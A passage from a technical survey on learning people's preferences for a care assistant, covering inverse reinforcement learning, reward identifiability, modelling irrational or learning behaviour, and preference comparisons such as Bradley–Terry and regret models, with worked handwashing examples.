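A more recent estimator by Adusumilli and Eckardt, also covered in the survey, learns the later event counts directly from recorded sequences of state, action and next state, so it does not require a separate model of the transitions. This helps when the state includes things that are hard to model, but the estimator still assumes that people's expectations match what usually happens.

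### Learning about one person with help from others

A care assistant may have only a few weeks of behaviour from which to learn a person's preferences. *Learning an Agent's Utility Function by Observing Behavior* (Chajewska, Koller and Ormoneit, 2001) addresses this shortage by starting from a prior over utilities based on other people. It considers choices in decision trees, which show a person's options and the chance events that follow each one. Each choice rules out the utilities under which a different branch would have been better. The method samples at random from what remains of the prior and uses the samples to predict what the person will do next.

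The prior could come from earlier interviews, such as those about prenatal testing. *Utilities as Random Variables* describes a population as a mixture of groups, each with its own typical utilities and some variation around them. A new person's choices then help show which group they belong to.

For example, suppose 80% of earlier caregivers valued a handover at about 60, the other 20% valued it at about 15, and all had a c of 4. A new caregiver waits first in the only session on record. With softmax choice and σ = 5, caregivers in the larger group would wait first 3% of the time and those in the smaller group 48% of the time. The probability that the new caregiver belongs to the smaller group rises from 20% to 82%. If the caregiver waits first again in the next session, it rises to 99%.

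Chajewska and colleagues assume that people maximise expected utility without error and that the observer knows which probabilities they have in mind. Under those assumptions, the first session would have ruled out the larger group completely. Softmax choice allows for errors and so leads to a more cautious inference, but it still assumes the two sessions are independent evidence. If the caregiver was following a supervisor's rule on both days, the second session adds almost no information.

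### A wheelchair and a feeding robot

Atrash and Pineau (2009), in *A Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Approach for Customizing Human-Robot Interfaces*, applied a similar idea to a robotic wheelchair that follows spoken commands. Speech recognition was unreliable, so the wheelchair had to decide when to act on a command and when to ask for clarification. The right choice depends partly on how much the user minds being asked. Atrash and Pineau wanted to learn this preference while people used the wheelchair, because they doubted that people give reliable answers about hypothetical situations.

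In this method, the wheelchair asks the user or a human operator which action is best at that moment. A program keeps 20 candidate reward functions and works out the best policy for each. When a policy agrees with the person's answer, its reward function gains influence over which new candidates the program generates. The program regularly replaces the three least likely candidates. The method falls somewhere between observing and asking, since the person answers questions, but only about what to do in the current situation.

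Seven people tried the wheelchair on 20 to 25 tasks each, such as moving forward or turning, and the researchers recorded 263 phrases. In the learning experiments, the program learned from "best" actions chosen by a reference model with known rewards, not from these people's preferences. The program started from a distorted copy of that model and had to learn only the penalties for asking someone to repeat a command, asking a relevant follow-up question, and asking an irrelevant one.

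Agreement with the reference model increased during learning but stayed between 80 and 160 actions out of every 1,000. Atrash and Pineau blamed the low agreement on the small amount of data and an uninformative starting point. The experiment shows that the program could learn something from being told the best action, but not that it could learn what a wheelchair user wants.

More recent work on physical assistance has the same gap. *Learning Human-Aware Robot Policies for Adaptive Assistance* (Qin, Ban and colleagues, 2024) presents a robot controller for feeding, giving drinks and washing someone in bed. The robot is rewarded for completing the task, while the person also cares about spills, unwanted contact and excessive force. The robot estimates how much each concern matters to the person from how the two move together, without asking any questions. It also predicts the person's next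 movements so that it can adapt to them.

Qin and colleagues report better task performance and greater user satisfaction, but the users were simulated, and "satisfaction" was the reward the researchers assigned them. Reinforcement learning trained the simulated users to maximise that reward, so their movements reflected their preferences by design. A real person who turns away from a spoon may dislike the robot's speed, or may be full, in pain or distracted by a noise. The simulation cannot show whether the robot would tell these causes apart.

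### Route preferences from 110 million trips

The evidence from real behaviour is much stronger for route planning. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2023) used 110 million trips on a road network with about 200 million states, and tested the fitted rewards on another 10 million trips from different dates. The recorded features included predicted travel time, distance, road type, speed limit and surface condition.

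The comparison also shows how much each part of the procedure contributes. The table gives the percentage of car trips in nine test cities for which the predicted route exactly matched the real one.

| Model | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| Fastest route | 40.3% |
| Fastest route with penalties set by hand | 42.7% |
| Simple fitted reward, people always take the best route | 42.4% |
| Simple fitted reward, noisy choice | 45.2% |
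| Detailed fitted reward, noisy choice | 50.1% |
| Detailed fitted reward, noisy choice for the first ten steps only | 50.3% |

The designers chose the penalties in the second row by hand, including those for U-turns and unpaved roads, much as COACH's designers chose the penalty for a prompt. Fitting a simple reward function did no better than these penalties when the model assumed perfect choices. Allowing for noise in the choices added almost three percentage points, and a more detailed reward function added another five. It combined a neural network with a separate number for every stretch of road, about 360 million numbers in all.

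The model in the last row assumes that people consider many possible routes for the next ten steps and only the best route after that. It was slightly more accurate than the model that includes all routes to the destination, and it took much less time to train. Barnes and colleagues suggest that it may also be closer to how people plan.

For car trips worldwide, exact matches rose from 43% with hand-set penalties to 50% with the fitted rewards. That is a relative increase of 16%, the lower end of the reported 16% to 24% improvement in route quality. The upper end is for mopeds and other two-wheelers. Both figures measure how well the model predicts the routes people take, not how satisfied they are with the recommendations. The recorded drivers were using the app's navigation, so some were presumably following its existing suggestions.

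The detailed reward function also captured things other than preferences. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because it has a gate, although the gate is never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, so the program gave it a large positive reward. This improved the predictions by cancelling out the error in the map, but the reward is not evidence that drivers prefer roads with gates.

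## What behaviour cannot settle

A reward function can predict behaviour well and still be wrong, as happened with the gated road in Nottingham. One reason is that many different reward functions predict exactly the same behaviour, even when the response model is correct. The other is that if the response model is wrong, for instance because people were not free to choose, a program can infer, with high confidence, preferences that nobody has. Collecting more recordings of the same kind solves neither problem.

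### Rewards that predict the same behaviour

A reward function is *identifiable* if unlimited recordings would single it out. To see why recordings from one environment cannot do this, take any reward function r and give each state s an arbitrary number ψ(s), called its *potential*. Then define a new reward function:

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) ψ(s′) − ψ(s)

It adds the discounted average potential of the next state and subtracts the potential of the present one. Suppose that this lowers the value of each state by its potential, so that V′(s) = V(s) − ψ(s). The value of taking action a is then

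Q′(s, a) = r′(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) [V(s′) − ψ(s′)] = Q(s, a) − ψ(s)

because the two terms in ψ(s′) cancel. Every action in state s loses the same amount, ψ(s). Softmax choice depends only on differences between actions, so the person behaves exactly as before. Putting Q′ into the soft Bellman equation gives V′(s) = V(s) − ψ(s), which confirms the starting assumption.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that no other reward functions fit if the noise scale and discount factor are known. They also explain the size of the gap by counting. With 90 states and 10 actions, there are 900 rewards to find. The choice probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so the recordings give only nine independent numbers per state, or 810 in all. The 90 missing numbers are the potentials, one for each state.

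The ambiguity is harmless while the transition probabilities stay the same, but a new assistant changes them. Suppose a person hesitates at the sink. They carry on 80% of the time if the caregiver prompts them and 70% of the time if the caregiver waits. Anyone who carries on finishes, which earns a reward of 100, and each prompt reduces the reward by 4. The expected reward is therefore 76 for prompting and 70 for waiting. The three reward functions in the table differ only in the potential of the "carrying on" state. In the last row, a recording replaces the caregiver's voice, and only 72% of people carry on after hearing it.

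| | ψ = 0 (true rewards) | ψ = 50 | ψ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for prompting | −4 | 36 | 76 |
| Reward for waiting | 0 | 35 | 70 |
| Reward for carrying on and finishing | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Lead of prompting over waiting, caregiver's voice | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Lead of prompting over waiting, recorded voice | −2 | 2 | 6 |

In the last column, finishing has zero reward and the caregiver seems to enjoy prompting for its own sake. This is the same confusion of reward with value, but here it comes from a program instead of a person. An assistant with those rewards would keep prompting even if its prompts had no effect.

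The mistake arises because the new rewards have the old transition probabilities built into them, so the 76 points for prompting stay at 76 when prompts stop working. Cao and colleagues recall a 1999 result by Ng and colleagues, in which the potential term instead depends on the state the person actually reaches next. Rewards adjusted that way have the same optimal policies as the original rewards, whatever the transition probabilities are.

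### What would single out the reward

Designers can remove the ambiguity by assuming they know the reward for one action in every state. In the example, if waiting has no reward of its own, only the first column is possible. Rawat and Rust describe a study of serialised fiction in which Lee and colleagues assume that readers who stop reading get a reward of zero from then on. The running example also relies on this kind of assumption, since only endings and prompts count. But Rawat and Rust warn that the assumption is "far from innocuous". If standing at a cold basin is unpleasant, waiting has a negative reward, and the wrong rewards will fit the recordings just as well.

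Another restriction is that rewards depend only on the state. If transitions are also deterministic, one family of methods can separate rewards from potentials. Rawat and Rust report a test of this approach on a simulated four-legged robot with two of its legs disabled. A program using a reward learned in this way developed a new crawling gait, while one trained to imitate the original behaviour failed completely. Handwashing meets neither condition, because prompting itself lowers the reward and people respond to prompts unpredictably.

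*Watching the same preferences in two environments* requires weaker assumptions about the rewards. Suppose the caregiver also works with people who respond to only 72% of prompts. With the true rewards, the caregiver will favour waiting there, which rules out the other two columns. Cao and colleagues prove that two environments identify the reward, up to a constant added to every entry, if their transitions or discount factors differ enough. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states the condition in terms of potentials: the reward stays ambiguous if non-constant potentials can alter it in the same way in both environments. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a necessary and sufficient condition, so designers can check in advance whether a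 planned pair of environments is enough.

A pair can pass that check and still be of little practical use. If the second group responded to 79% of prompts, an error of half a point in the estimated lead would shift the estimate of ψ by 50. If it responded to 72%, the same error would shift the estimate by about 6. Cao and colleagues likewise note that their general result is reliable in practice only if small errors in the estimated policies do not produce large errors in the solution.

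Different planning horizons can also help. A caregiver who considered only the present would wait under the first column, because a prompt immediately lowers the reward by 4, and would prompt under the other two. But the observer has to know how far ahead each person plans. In a small test problem, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) found that whatever discount factors the researchers assumed for two experts, some reward function explained both experts' behaviour. About 40% of those reward functions generalised badly to new tasks.

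A deadline has a similar effect. When one step remains, the person doesn't need to plan beyond the ending, so differences between actions reveal immediate rewards. Cao and colleagues show that behaviour under a deadline can identify a reward that doesn't change over time, if the observer knows the value of each ending and the person's actions lead to varied enough sequences of states.

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) lets the observer design the tasks. In each task, the person starts in some state and either stays there or moves to a reference state. The observer adds a known bonus or penalty to staying and sees what the person does. The person answers this bound query by acting, and one demonstration covers every state. Seven demonstrations narrow the possible range of every state's reward to less than 1% of its original width. The method assumes that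 people choose perfectly and that an experimenter can attach bonuses to states at will, which would be hard to arrange at the sinks in a care home.

If the assistant cannot choose its tasks, Amin and colleagues cannot guarantee that it will ever learn the reward. They can still limit the number of tasks in which it proposes a noticeably bad policy, if the person spots each bad policy and demonstrates a better one. The limit grows roughly with the square of the number of unknown weights.

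Some predictions are safe without any of this. All three columns show a lead of 6 as long as the prompts are in the caregiver's own voice. In all three, the lead would fall to 4 if each prompt carried a known extra penalty of 2, because the potentials still cancel. Their predictions would also match if an option disappeared and the remaining options worked as before. Rawat and Rust cite work by Kalouptsidi and colleagues and by van der Laan and colleagues that establishes broader classes of safe predictions. Designers can therefore use ambiguous rewards to compare policies that the caregiver could already follow, but not to judge an assistant whose prompts work differently.

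### Separating preferences from irrationality

So far, the observer has known how people turn preferences into actions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption. It describes a person by a reward function and a *planner*, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the resulting policy and has to infer both the reward function and the planner from it.

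Any reward function can then explain any behaviour, given a suitable planner. Take a caregiver who always waits first. At least four explanations fit:

- The caregiver wants people to finish, minds prompting them, and plans well.
- The caregiver wants nothing in particular and waits out of habit.
- The caregiver gets a reward for doing whatever they in fact do, and plans perfectly.
- The caregiver wants the opposite of what the first explanation says, and always picks the worst policy by their own standards.

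These explanations predict the same actions in every situation, so watching the caregiver in more environments cannot distinguish them. That makes this problem worse than the ambiguity over potentials. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever policy an assistant follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half the worst possible.

When theories fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. They argue that any explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the person's policy, so it cannot be much simpler than the policy. The habit and perfect-planning explanations need only the policy and a few extra lines of code, so they are close to the minimum. A sensible explanation needs more, because it must specify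 which actions are mistakes and how large each mistake is. A preference for simplicity therefore favours the wrong explanations.

The last step is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by pointing out how detailed human biases are, how much people disagree about what counts as rational, and how long philosophers have failed to find a simple rule. The first two steps also depend on the programming language, since one could be designed in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. However, the argument for the fourth explanation does not depend on the conjecture. Reversing both the reward and the planner takes very little code, so if the sensible explanation is simple, the reversed version is almost as simple.

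The difference between a mistake and a preference matters to the designer of an assistant, who wants to improve on what people do. This answers the objection that the same argument would make physics impossible, since a physicist can also divide the world into laws and starting conditions in absurd ways. A physicist who only wants predictions can accept any division that predicts correctly.

Another reply is to look at how the person reaches a decision. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice holds a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and be judging the odds from the cards. Or she may want Bob to win, and his confidence has misled her into thinking that he will. She makes the same call either way, but an observer could tell from her reasoning which goal she has. This helps only if the observer can tell what her thoughts refer to, which is easier to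 do with a written program than with a brain.

The most practical reply is that designers always start with some assumptions. The running example gives unaided completion 100 points and no completion 0, which rules out a caregiver who wants people to fail. Armstrong and Mindermann call such choices normative assumptions and accept that people make them all the time, often in similar ways. Their result shows that designers have to supply these assumptions themselves, because they cannot be inferred from the recordings. Interviews require them too, because an answer to a standard gamble is also behaviour, and an analyst has to decide whether it reflects a preference or a bias.

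### Errors that do no harm

A response model can be wrong and still lead to the right recommendation. The caregiver waits first in 60 sessions out of 100, prompts often in 20 and hands over early in 20. Softmax choice may be the wrong formula, but any model in which better options are chosen more often will rank "Wait first" highest, which is all the designers need to recommend one of these three policies.

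An error in the noise scale that was harmless for the observed policies can change the recommendation when a new policy is considered. Earlier, a noise scale of 2 gave roughly c = 4.1 and h = 19 for this caregiver, and a noise scale of 5 gave c = 5.2 and h = 8. A hypothetical fourth policy uses two prompts on average, gets 60% of people to complete the task and hands over the other 40%. With the first set of weights, it beats "Wait first" by 59.6 to 57.8, but with the second it loses by 53.0 to 54.5.

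The more serious errors change which option looks best. *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) cites Skalse and Abate's warning that a wrong response model can badly affect the explanations, predictions and recommendations drawn from an inferred reward. Several such errors are likely in care.

### When nobody was free to take over

Suppose a caregiver shares the patient's values, h = 60 and c = 4, but always waits first because no colleague is free to take over. "Wait first" is the better of the two remaining policies, by 58 to 56. An observer who assumes the caregiver chose freely among all three policies concludes that the caregiver dislikes handing over, and might settle on h = 20 and c = 4, which makes "Wait first" worth 58 and each of the others 56.

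The designers then install the assistant on a ward where somebody is always available. Using the inferred values, it still waits first. "Hand over early" is worth 76 by the person's true values, so the assistant loses 18 points in every session.

Extra data make the observer more confident in the error. With softmax choice and σ = 5, a caregiver with a free choice would wait first in 43% of sessions if h were 20, but in 2.6% if h were 60. Each recorded session therefore favours the wrong value, 20, by a factor of about 16, and three sessions together favour it by a factor of more than 4,000.

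An observer who knows that handing over was impossible learns nothing about h from the recordings. If every h from 0 to 100 was equally likely beforehand, the average stays at 50. With c = 4, "Hand over early" is then worth 71 on average and "Wait first" is worth 58. This observer therefore recommends "Hand over early", the better policy, while claiming to know less about h.

Programs can try to infer which options were unavailable. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) simulated travellers crossing a small grid. Half preferred grass and half preferred rock, and none could enter water. The program had to learn both preferences and the forbidden squares from 20 unlabelled journeys. It looked for squares that nobody had visited and marked them as forbidden if that made the recorded journeys more probable. It found the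 water but also marked some ordinary squares that the travellers had no reason to visit.

For the caregiver, the opposite mistake would be to treat handing over as unavailable when it was possible all along. If h really is 20, a program that makes this mistake will leave h at 50 and recommend "Hand over early", which loses 2 points per session. The easiest remedy is to record at each session whether anyone could have taken over.

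### Information missing from the recordings

*Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease with two treatments. Treatment A suits the quarter of patients who have low blood pressure, and treatment B suits the rest. Doctors always choose correctly, but the data don't include blood pressure. An ordinary method therefore concludes that B is the better treatment and that doctors choose wrongly a quarter of the time.

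Benac and colleagues estimate how much information would have to be missing for the decisions to make sense. Their program first fits one reward function to all patients. Keeping that function fixed, it then looks for the smallest adjustments for each patient that make the recorded actions look optimal. They tested it on simulated cancer treatment with known information removed, and on real records of intensive-care staff treating low blood pressure.

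| Information the program could use | Actions matched by one shared reward | Actions matched with adjustments | Average size of adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer: all but one measurement | 94% | 98% | 0.54 |
| Cancer: two measurements and time | 92% | 97% | 0.91 |
| Cancer: time only | 88% | 96% | 1.65 |
| Intensive care: all recorded measurements | 63% | 89% | 5.63 |
| Intensive care: weak predictors and time | 55% | 91% | 13.56 |
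| Intensive care: time only | 55% | 90% | 13.66 |

The adjustments grew as useful information disappeared, and adding measurements that predicted little hardly changed them. But the higher match rates do not prove that the missing information exists, because the program fits the adjustments to the same actions it then matches. The method also assumes that the staff were nearly always right, so if some of them treated patients badly, the program would report this as missing information too. The method may be most useful for identifying which decisions to ask doctors about. In the cancer data, the large adjustments clustered around the months in which the shared reward predicted treatment poorly, and a designer could ask doctors what they knew at those points.

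### People who are still learning

A new caregiver tries different approaches before settling on a routine. Suppose the caregiver can choose only "Prompt often" or "Wait first", uses each in 20 of the first 40 sessions, and then waits first in 54 of the next 60. With σ = 5, the later sessions imply a penalty of 7.0 per prompt, but all 100 together imply only 5.1, because the observer mistakes early experiments for a weaker dislike of prompting.

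In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) work out what an observer can recover in such cases. They first assume only that the learner's average loss per decision shrinks towards zero. The observer can then find good actions by copying what the learner last did in the same state. The observer's total loss exceeds the learner's by at most a small fixed amount for each state.

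Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove, however, that for any method of estimating the sizes of the rewards, some learner of this kind will keep the estimates wrong indefinitely. A learner who ends up always choosing the best option never shows whether it is better by 1 point or by 50. If learners instead keep making softmax choices as their judgement improves, their choices remain inconsistent, and the observer can recover the rewards from how often they choose each action, once the scale is fixed.

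These theorems are about idealised learners, and real caregivers may fit neither description. They do suggest that an assistant could use recordings of a trainee to copy the routine the trainee arrives at, but that designers who need h and c to assess a new policy should not expect to get them from that routine.

### Attitudes to risk

Most response models assume that people maximise their expected total reward, so only averages count. Lazzati and Metelli expect most people to behave differently. In their example, someone chooses between €50 for certain and a gamble that pays €150 or nothing. With €1,000 in their wallet, they may well gamble, but with an empty wallet they would probably take the €50. The choice depends on what they have earned so far, which ordinary models leave out of the state.

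Lazzati and Metelli therefore assume that people maximise the expected value of U(total reward), where U is a utility function. A person avoids risk if U flattens as the total rises and seeks risk if U steepens. When the outcome of every action is certain, U makes no difference to what the person chooses, because a larger total is always better.

The value h = 60 from the standard gamble already reflects how the person feels about risk within a single session, but people may care about the whole day. A caregiver might let someone try alone after a good morning and step in early after two failures. An observer who treats the sessions separately will see these choices as inconsistent and attribute them to noise.

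The choices do not determine the utility function U either. Even when the observer knows all the rewards, many utility functions fit the same behaviour, and Lazzati and Metelli show that some of them give wrong predictions once the transition probabilities or the rewards change. Observing the person in several environments rules out some of these functions. Lazzati and Metelli leave the harder problem of learning both U and the rewards for later work, although in care both are usually unknown.

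### Forgetting and acting on impulse

Softmax choice treats mistakes as independent slips that are rarer the more the person loses by them, but forgetting doesn't work that way. Someone like the resident in the COACH trial who left out the soap might use it in 20% of sessions. With σ = 5, softmax choice implies that using it is worth about 7 points less to her than leaving it out. But she could also be forgetting about soap in 79% of sessions and using it 95% of the time when she remembers, in which case using it is worth about 15 points more. An assistant would stop mentioning soap if it were built on the first explanation, but would remind her if it were built on the second.

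Handing her the soap would help to tell the two explanations apart, if the designers assume that this affects her memory and not her wishes. Neither explanation fits the real resident neatly, because she responded to a human's request but not to COACH's prompts.

Impulses cause a similar problem. A caregiver may intend to give people time and still prompt too soon whenever a session drags on. Armstrong and Mindermann note that such repeated mistakes mislead a method that assumes mistakes are random, because each repetition is counted as fresh evidence of a preference. They describe how Evans and colleagues build weaknesses into the response model, such as looking only a few steps ahead or overweighting immediate rewards, and estimate them together with the person's preferences. The designers still have to decide which weaknesses to include. If they leave out impatience, the model can't treat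 the caregiver's early prompts as mistakes and will attribute them to a dislike of waiting.

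## Comparing candidate policies and courses of events

Designers can learn about preferences that behaviour doesn't show by giving people two options and asking which is better. A caregiver who tends to prompt too soon may see, when watching a recording, that waiting would have been better. One who never hands over because no colleague is free can still say whether they would have liked to. Interpreting the answers still requires a response model, and their meaning depends on what kind of option people compare.

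### What to put side by side

People can compare outcomes, recorded episodes, summaries of events or whole policies. The table gives an example of each for the prompting assistant. The last column shows what follows if someone who makes no mistakes prefers the first option.

| Kind | First option | Second option | Implication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | Handover | No completion | h ≥ 0 |
| Episodes | One session: five prompts, then unaided completion | One session: one prompt, then a handover | h ≤ 100 − 4c |
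| Summaries | Ten sessions: 5 completions, 5 handovers, 10 prompts | Ten sessions: 7 completions, 3 failures, 30 prompts | h ≥ 40 − 4c |
| Policies | "Hand over early" | "Wait first" | h ≥ 40 − 4c |

Outcomes are the easiest to compare, but the answers show only their order. Someone with h = 60 and someone with h = 5 both prefer a handover to an unfinished wash. To find out how strongly someone prefers the handover, designers have to add a risk, as the standard gamble does, or a burden such as extra prompts.

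Recorded episodes let people see what happens instead of imagining it, but they also show things that have nothing to do with the reward. When 30 caregivers judged films of COACH's prompts, 22 commented on the phrasing. If a caregiver prefers one film because the voice is kinder, a program given only the endings and the number of prompts will treat the preference as evidence about h and c. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses part of this problem by having people label the reasons for each preference and training the reward model to predict both the labels and the choice.

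An episode also shows only one possible outcome of a policy. The person in the running example prefers the five-prompt session in the table to the handover, by 80 to 56. But "Hand over early" is a much better policy for them, because "Prompt often" fails in one session out of five and usually takes more prompts.

Summaries average out this luck and leave out the voice. They also leave out order and timing. In a summary, three prompts spread over a session look the same as three within ten seconds, and a handover at the first sign of trouble looks the same as one after a long struggle. If people care about such a difference, the designers have to count the two cases as separate events.

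People who compare whole policies judge long-run value directly. They don't have to rate individual states, such as standing at the sink, so they can't give a state's long-run value when the designers wanted its reward. But they must predict what each policy would do. A caregiver who believes that waiting leads to completion in 90% of sessions will favour "Wait first" even if they share the patient's preferences exactly. Designers can reduce the risk of wrong predictions by showing each policy's event counts and a few typical recordings.

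### How many answers a comparison takes

The usual response model for comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. It is softmax choice with two options:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(V(A)/σ) / [exp(V(A)/σ) + exp(V(B)/σ)] = 1 / (1 + exp(−[V(A) − V(B)]/σ))

The formula depends only on the difference between the two values, divided by the noise scale σ. *Interactive Q-Learning with Ordinal Rewards and Unreliable Tutor*, by Weng, Busa-Fekete and Hüllermeier, applies it to event-count summaries and replaces 1/σ with a precision parameter, which is zero for someone who guesses and infinite for someone who never makes a mistake.

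Suppose that the person in the running example compares policies with a noise scale of 10. How many answers would show that they are not just guessing? In n guesses, the share of answers in favour of one policy has a standard error of 0.5/√n. If p is the probability of choosing the better policy, its distance from 50% equals two standard errors when

n = 1 / (p − 0.5)²

| Comparison | Lead | Better policy chosen | Answers needed |
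|---|---|---|---|
| "Wait first" over "Prompt often" | 2 | 55% | about 400 |
| "Hand over early" over "Wait first" | 18 | 86% | about 8 |
| "Hand over early" over "Prompt often" | 20 | 88% | about 7 |

No caregiver could give 400 independent answers to the same question, because they would remember their first few answers. Pooling answers from many caregivers would help only if they had the same preferences. But a wrong choice between "Prompt often" and "Wait first" loses this person only 2 points per session, so designers can leave the question open. A wrong choice in the comparison that takes eight answers loses 18 points per session.

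Designers should therefore look for pairs where the lead could be large and they don't yet know which policy is ahead. With h between 0 and 100 and c between 0 and 10, the lead of "Hand over early" over "Prompt often" could range from −30 to 70, while the lead of "Wait first" over "Prompt often" could only range from −10 to 20.

Inconsistent answers also contain information about the size of a preference. If the designers know that σ is 10, shares of 55% and 86% imply leads of 2 and 18, from which they can calculate that c = 4 and h = 60. If they don't know σ, they learn only that one lead is nine times the other. The third pair in the table would not help them find σ, because its lead is the sum of the other two. They could instead add a pair whose lead they know, such as two imaginary policies with equal numbers of prompts and completion rates of 80% and 70%, a lead of 10 points. A person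 who chooses the better policy 73% of the time then has a noise scale of 10.

### Choosing which policies to compare

*Approximately-Optimal Queries for Planning in Reward-Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2017) considers a robot that can ask its operator one multiple-choice question with k possible answers. The question could be about anything, including rewards, outcomes or episodes. The paper adapts an earlier result by Cohn and colleagues to show that the robot loses nothing by considering only questions of the form "Which of these k policies is best?"

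Whatever question the robot asks, each answer would lead it to adopt some policy. The robot could instead offer those policies directly and let the operator choose. An operator who chooses correctly will do at least as well as under the original question, and sometimes better.

The earlier question "Is h at least 20?", which was worth 1 point on average, illustrates this. Someone with h = 15 and c = 9 would say no and get "Wait first", which is worth 43 to them. If offered both policies, they would pick "Hand over early", which is worth 48.5. Letting people choose directly between these two policies is worth 1.3 points on average. Letting them choose between "Hand over early" and "Prompt often" is worth 1.8, close to the 2.0 that designers would gain by learning h and c exactly.

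Real problems have too many policies to check every possible set. Zhang and colleagues start with the policy that is best on average and repeatedly add the one that most improves the expected value of the operator's choice. In the running example, this adds "Hand over early" first and "Prompt often" second. For a question with two options, the method guarantees that the expected value of the operator's choice is at least 75% of the best achievable. The guarantee falls towards 63% as the number of options grows.

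But Zhang and colleagues recognise that a policy covering every state may be too large and complex for an operator to reason about. They therefore use the ideal policy question as a target. The robot looks for a set of short episodes where the operator's choice would leave as little doubt as possible about which policy the operator would have chosen.

In simulations of a robot collecting rocks, with five or ten candidate reward functions, the method chose more useful episodes than two earlier methods when the question had two options. The earlier methods try to reduce uncertainty about the reward in general. The advantage shrank as the number of options grew. A driving simulation shows where the advantage comes from. Some of the simulated operators wanted to avoid other cars, some wanted to hit them, and some had a favourite lane. If the method can ask only one two-option question, the most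 useful thing to learn is whether the operator wants to hit other cars.

The operators were all simulated, and they answered without error by picking the episode most similar to what they would have done themselves. The theorem also requires correct answers. People who can judge an episode but not a policy may give more useful answers when asked about episodes, even though that question is inferior in theory.

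### Asking while computing the policy

Designers can also leave it to the planning program to discover which comparisons it needs. *Value iteration* is a standard way of finding the best policy, in which a program repeatedly compares the actions available in each state and updates the state's value. Weng and Zanuttini, in *Interactive Value Iteration for Markov Decision Processes with Unknown Rewards*, adapt it to rewards whose order is known but whose sizes are not. For each action, the program keeps a list of how many rewards of each kind should follow. It then compares two actions in up to three stages:

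1. If one action leads to at least as many rewards at or above every level, it is at least as good whatever the numbers are.
2. Otherwise, the program checks whether the person's earlier answers settle the matter.
3. If they don't, it asks the person which of the two bundles of rewards is better, and records the answer as a linear inequality.

A question might be whether a small and a large reward together are at least as good as two medium ones. Weng and Zanuttini prove that the number of questions needed to find an optimal policy is at most a polynomial in the size of the problem, so doubling the size multiplies the limit by no more than a fixed factor. The number of policies grows much faster, and a problem with 90 states and 10 actions has 10⁹⁰ of them. But a polynomial limit can still allow far more questions than a person would tolerate.

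Gilbert, Spanjaard and colleagues (2015), in *Reducing the Number of Queries in Interactive Value Iteration*, tested the method on a simulated version of COACH with 14 steps and five levels of prompt. The original method needed about 170 questions. Waiting until all the actions in a state were available for comparison cut this to 115, because a third action often beat both of the two being compared. Asking the most informative questions first reduced it to 78, and tolerating small errors in the early rounds reduced it to 71. In the problem of dividing resources between two servers, the same changes reduced the number from 189 to 66.

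Regan and Boutilier's method needed about 60 bound queries to find the optimal policy in a similar model of COACH, so comparisons don't seem to reduce the number of questions. Gilbert and colleagues favour comparisons because they expect them to be easier to answer, but they did not test this with people. The bundles being compared are discounted averages, so a caregiver might have to weigh 2.7 prompts and 0.4 handovers against 4.1 prompts and 0.2 handovers. A single wrong answer can also permanently rule out the true rewards.

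Weng and colleagues deal with wrong answers by fitting the Bradley–Terry model to all the person's answers so far. The program refits the model to random resamples of the answers to measure how much the estimated rewards vary, and it asks a new question only when the model can't predict the answer confidently. In randomly generated problems, replacing some answers with the model's predictions changed the estimated values by less than 1% of the largest reward, on average.

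### Clips of behaviour

The best-known use of comparisons began with simulated robots and video games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of clips lasting a second or two and asked which was better. A program fitted a neural-network reward function to the answers, trained a policy on it, and selected new clips from the policy's behaviour. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which people made in less than an hour.

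Companies later used the same idea to train language models, with people comparing replies instead of clips. Some newer methods skip the reward function and adjust the policy directly. *SP3O* (2026) does this for clips of behaviour. This is a disadvantage for a care assistant, because designers need the reward function's weights to assess a new policy.

Christiano and colleagues assumed that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward, and most later work has done the same. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people instead judge how far the decisions in a clip fell short of the best ones available. They call this shortfall *regret*. It refers to a single reward function, whereas minimax regret considers all the reward functions still thought possible. If V* is the value of a state under the best policy,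 and Q* the value of taking an action there and following the best policy afterwards, then

regret(clip) = Σ [V*(sₜ) − Q*(sₜ, aₜ)]

A third possibility is that people judge a clip by its results. They might add the rewards in the clip to the value of its last state, then subtract the value of its first state. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, call this the change in expected return.

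The earlier example of a person hesitating at the sink shows how these accounts differ. Finishing is worth 100. Prompting works 80% of the time and carries a penalty of 4, while waiting works 70% of the time and has no penalty, so prompting is worth 76 and waiting 70. Each clip in the table ends as soon as it is clear whether the person carries on.

| Clip | Total reward | Change in expected return | Regret |
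|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, person carries on | −4 | +20 | 0 |
| Prompt, person does not | −4 | −80 | 0 |
| Wait, person carries on | 0 | +24 | 6 |
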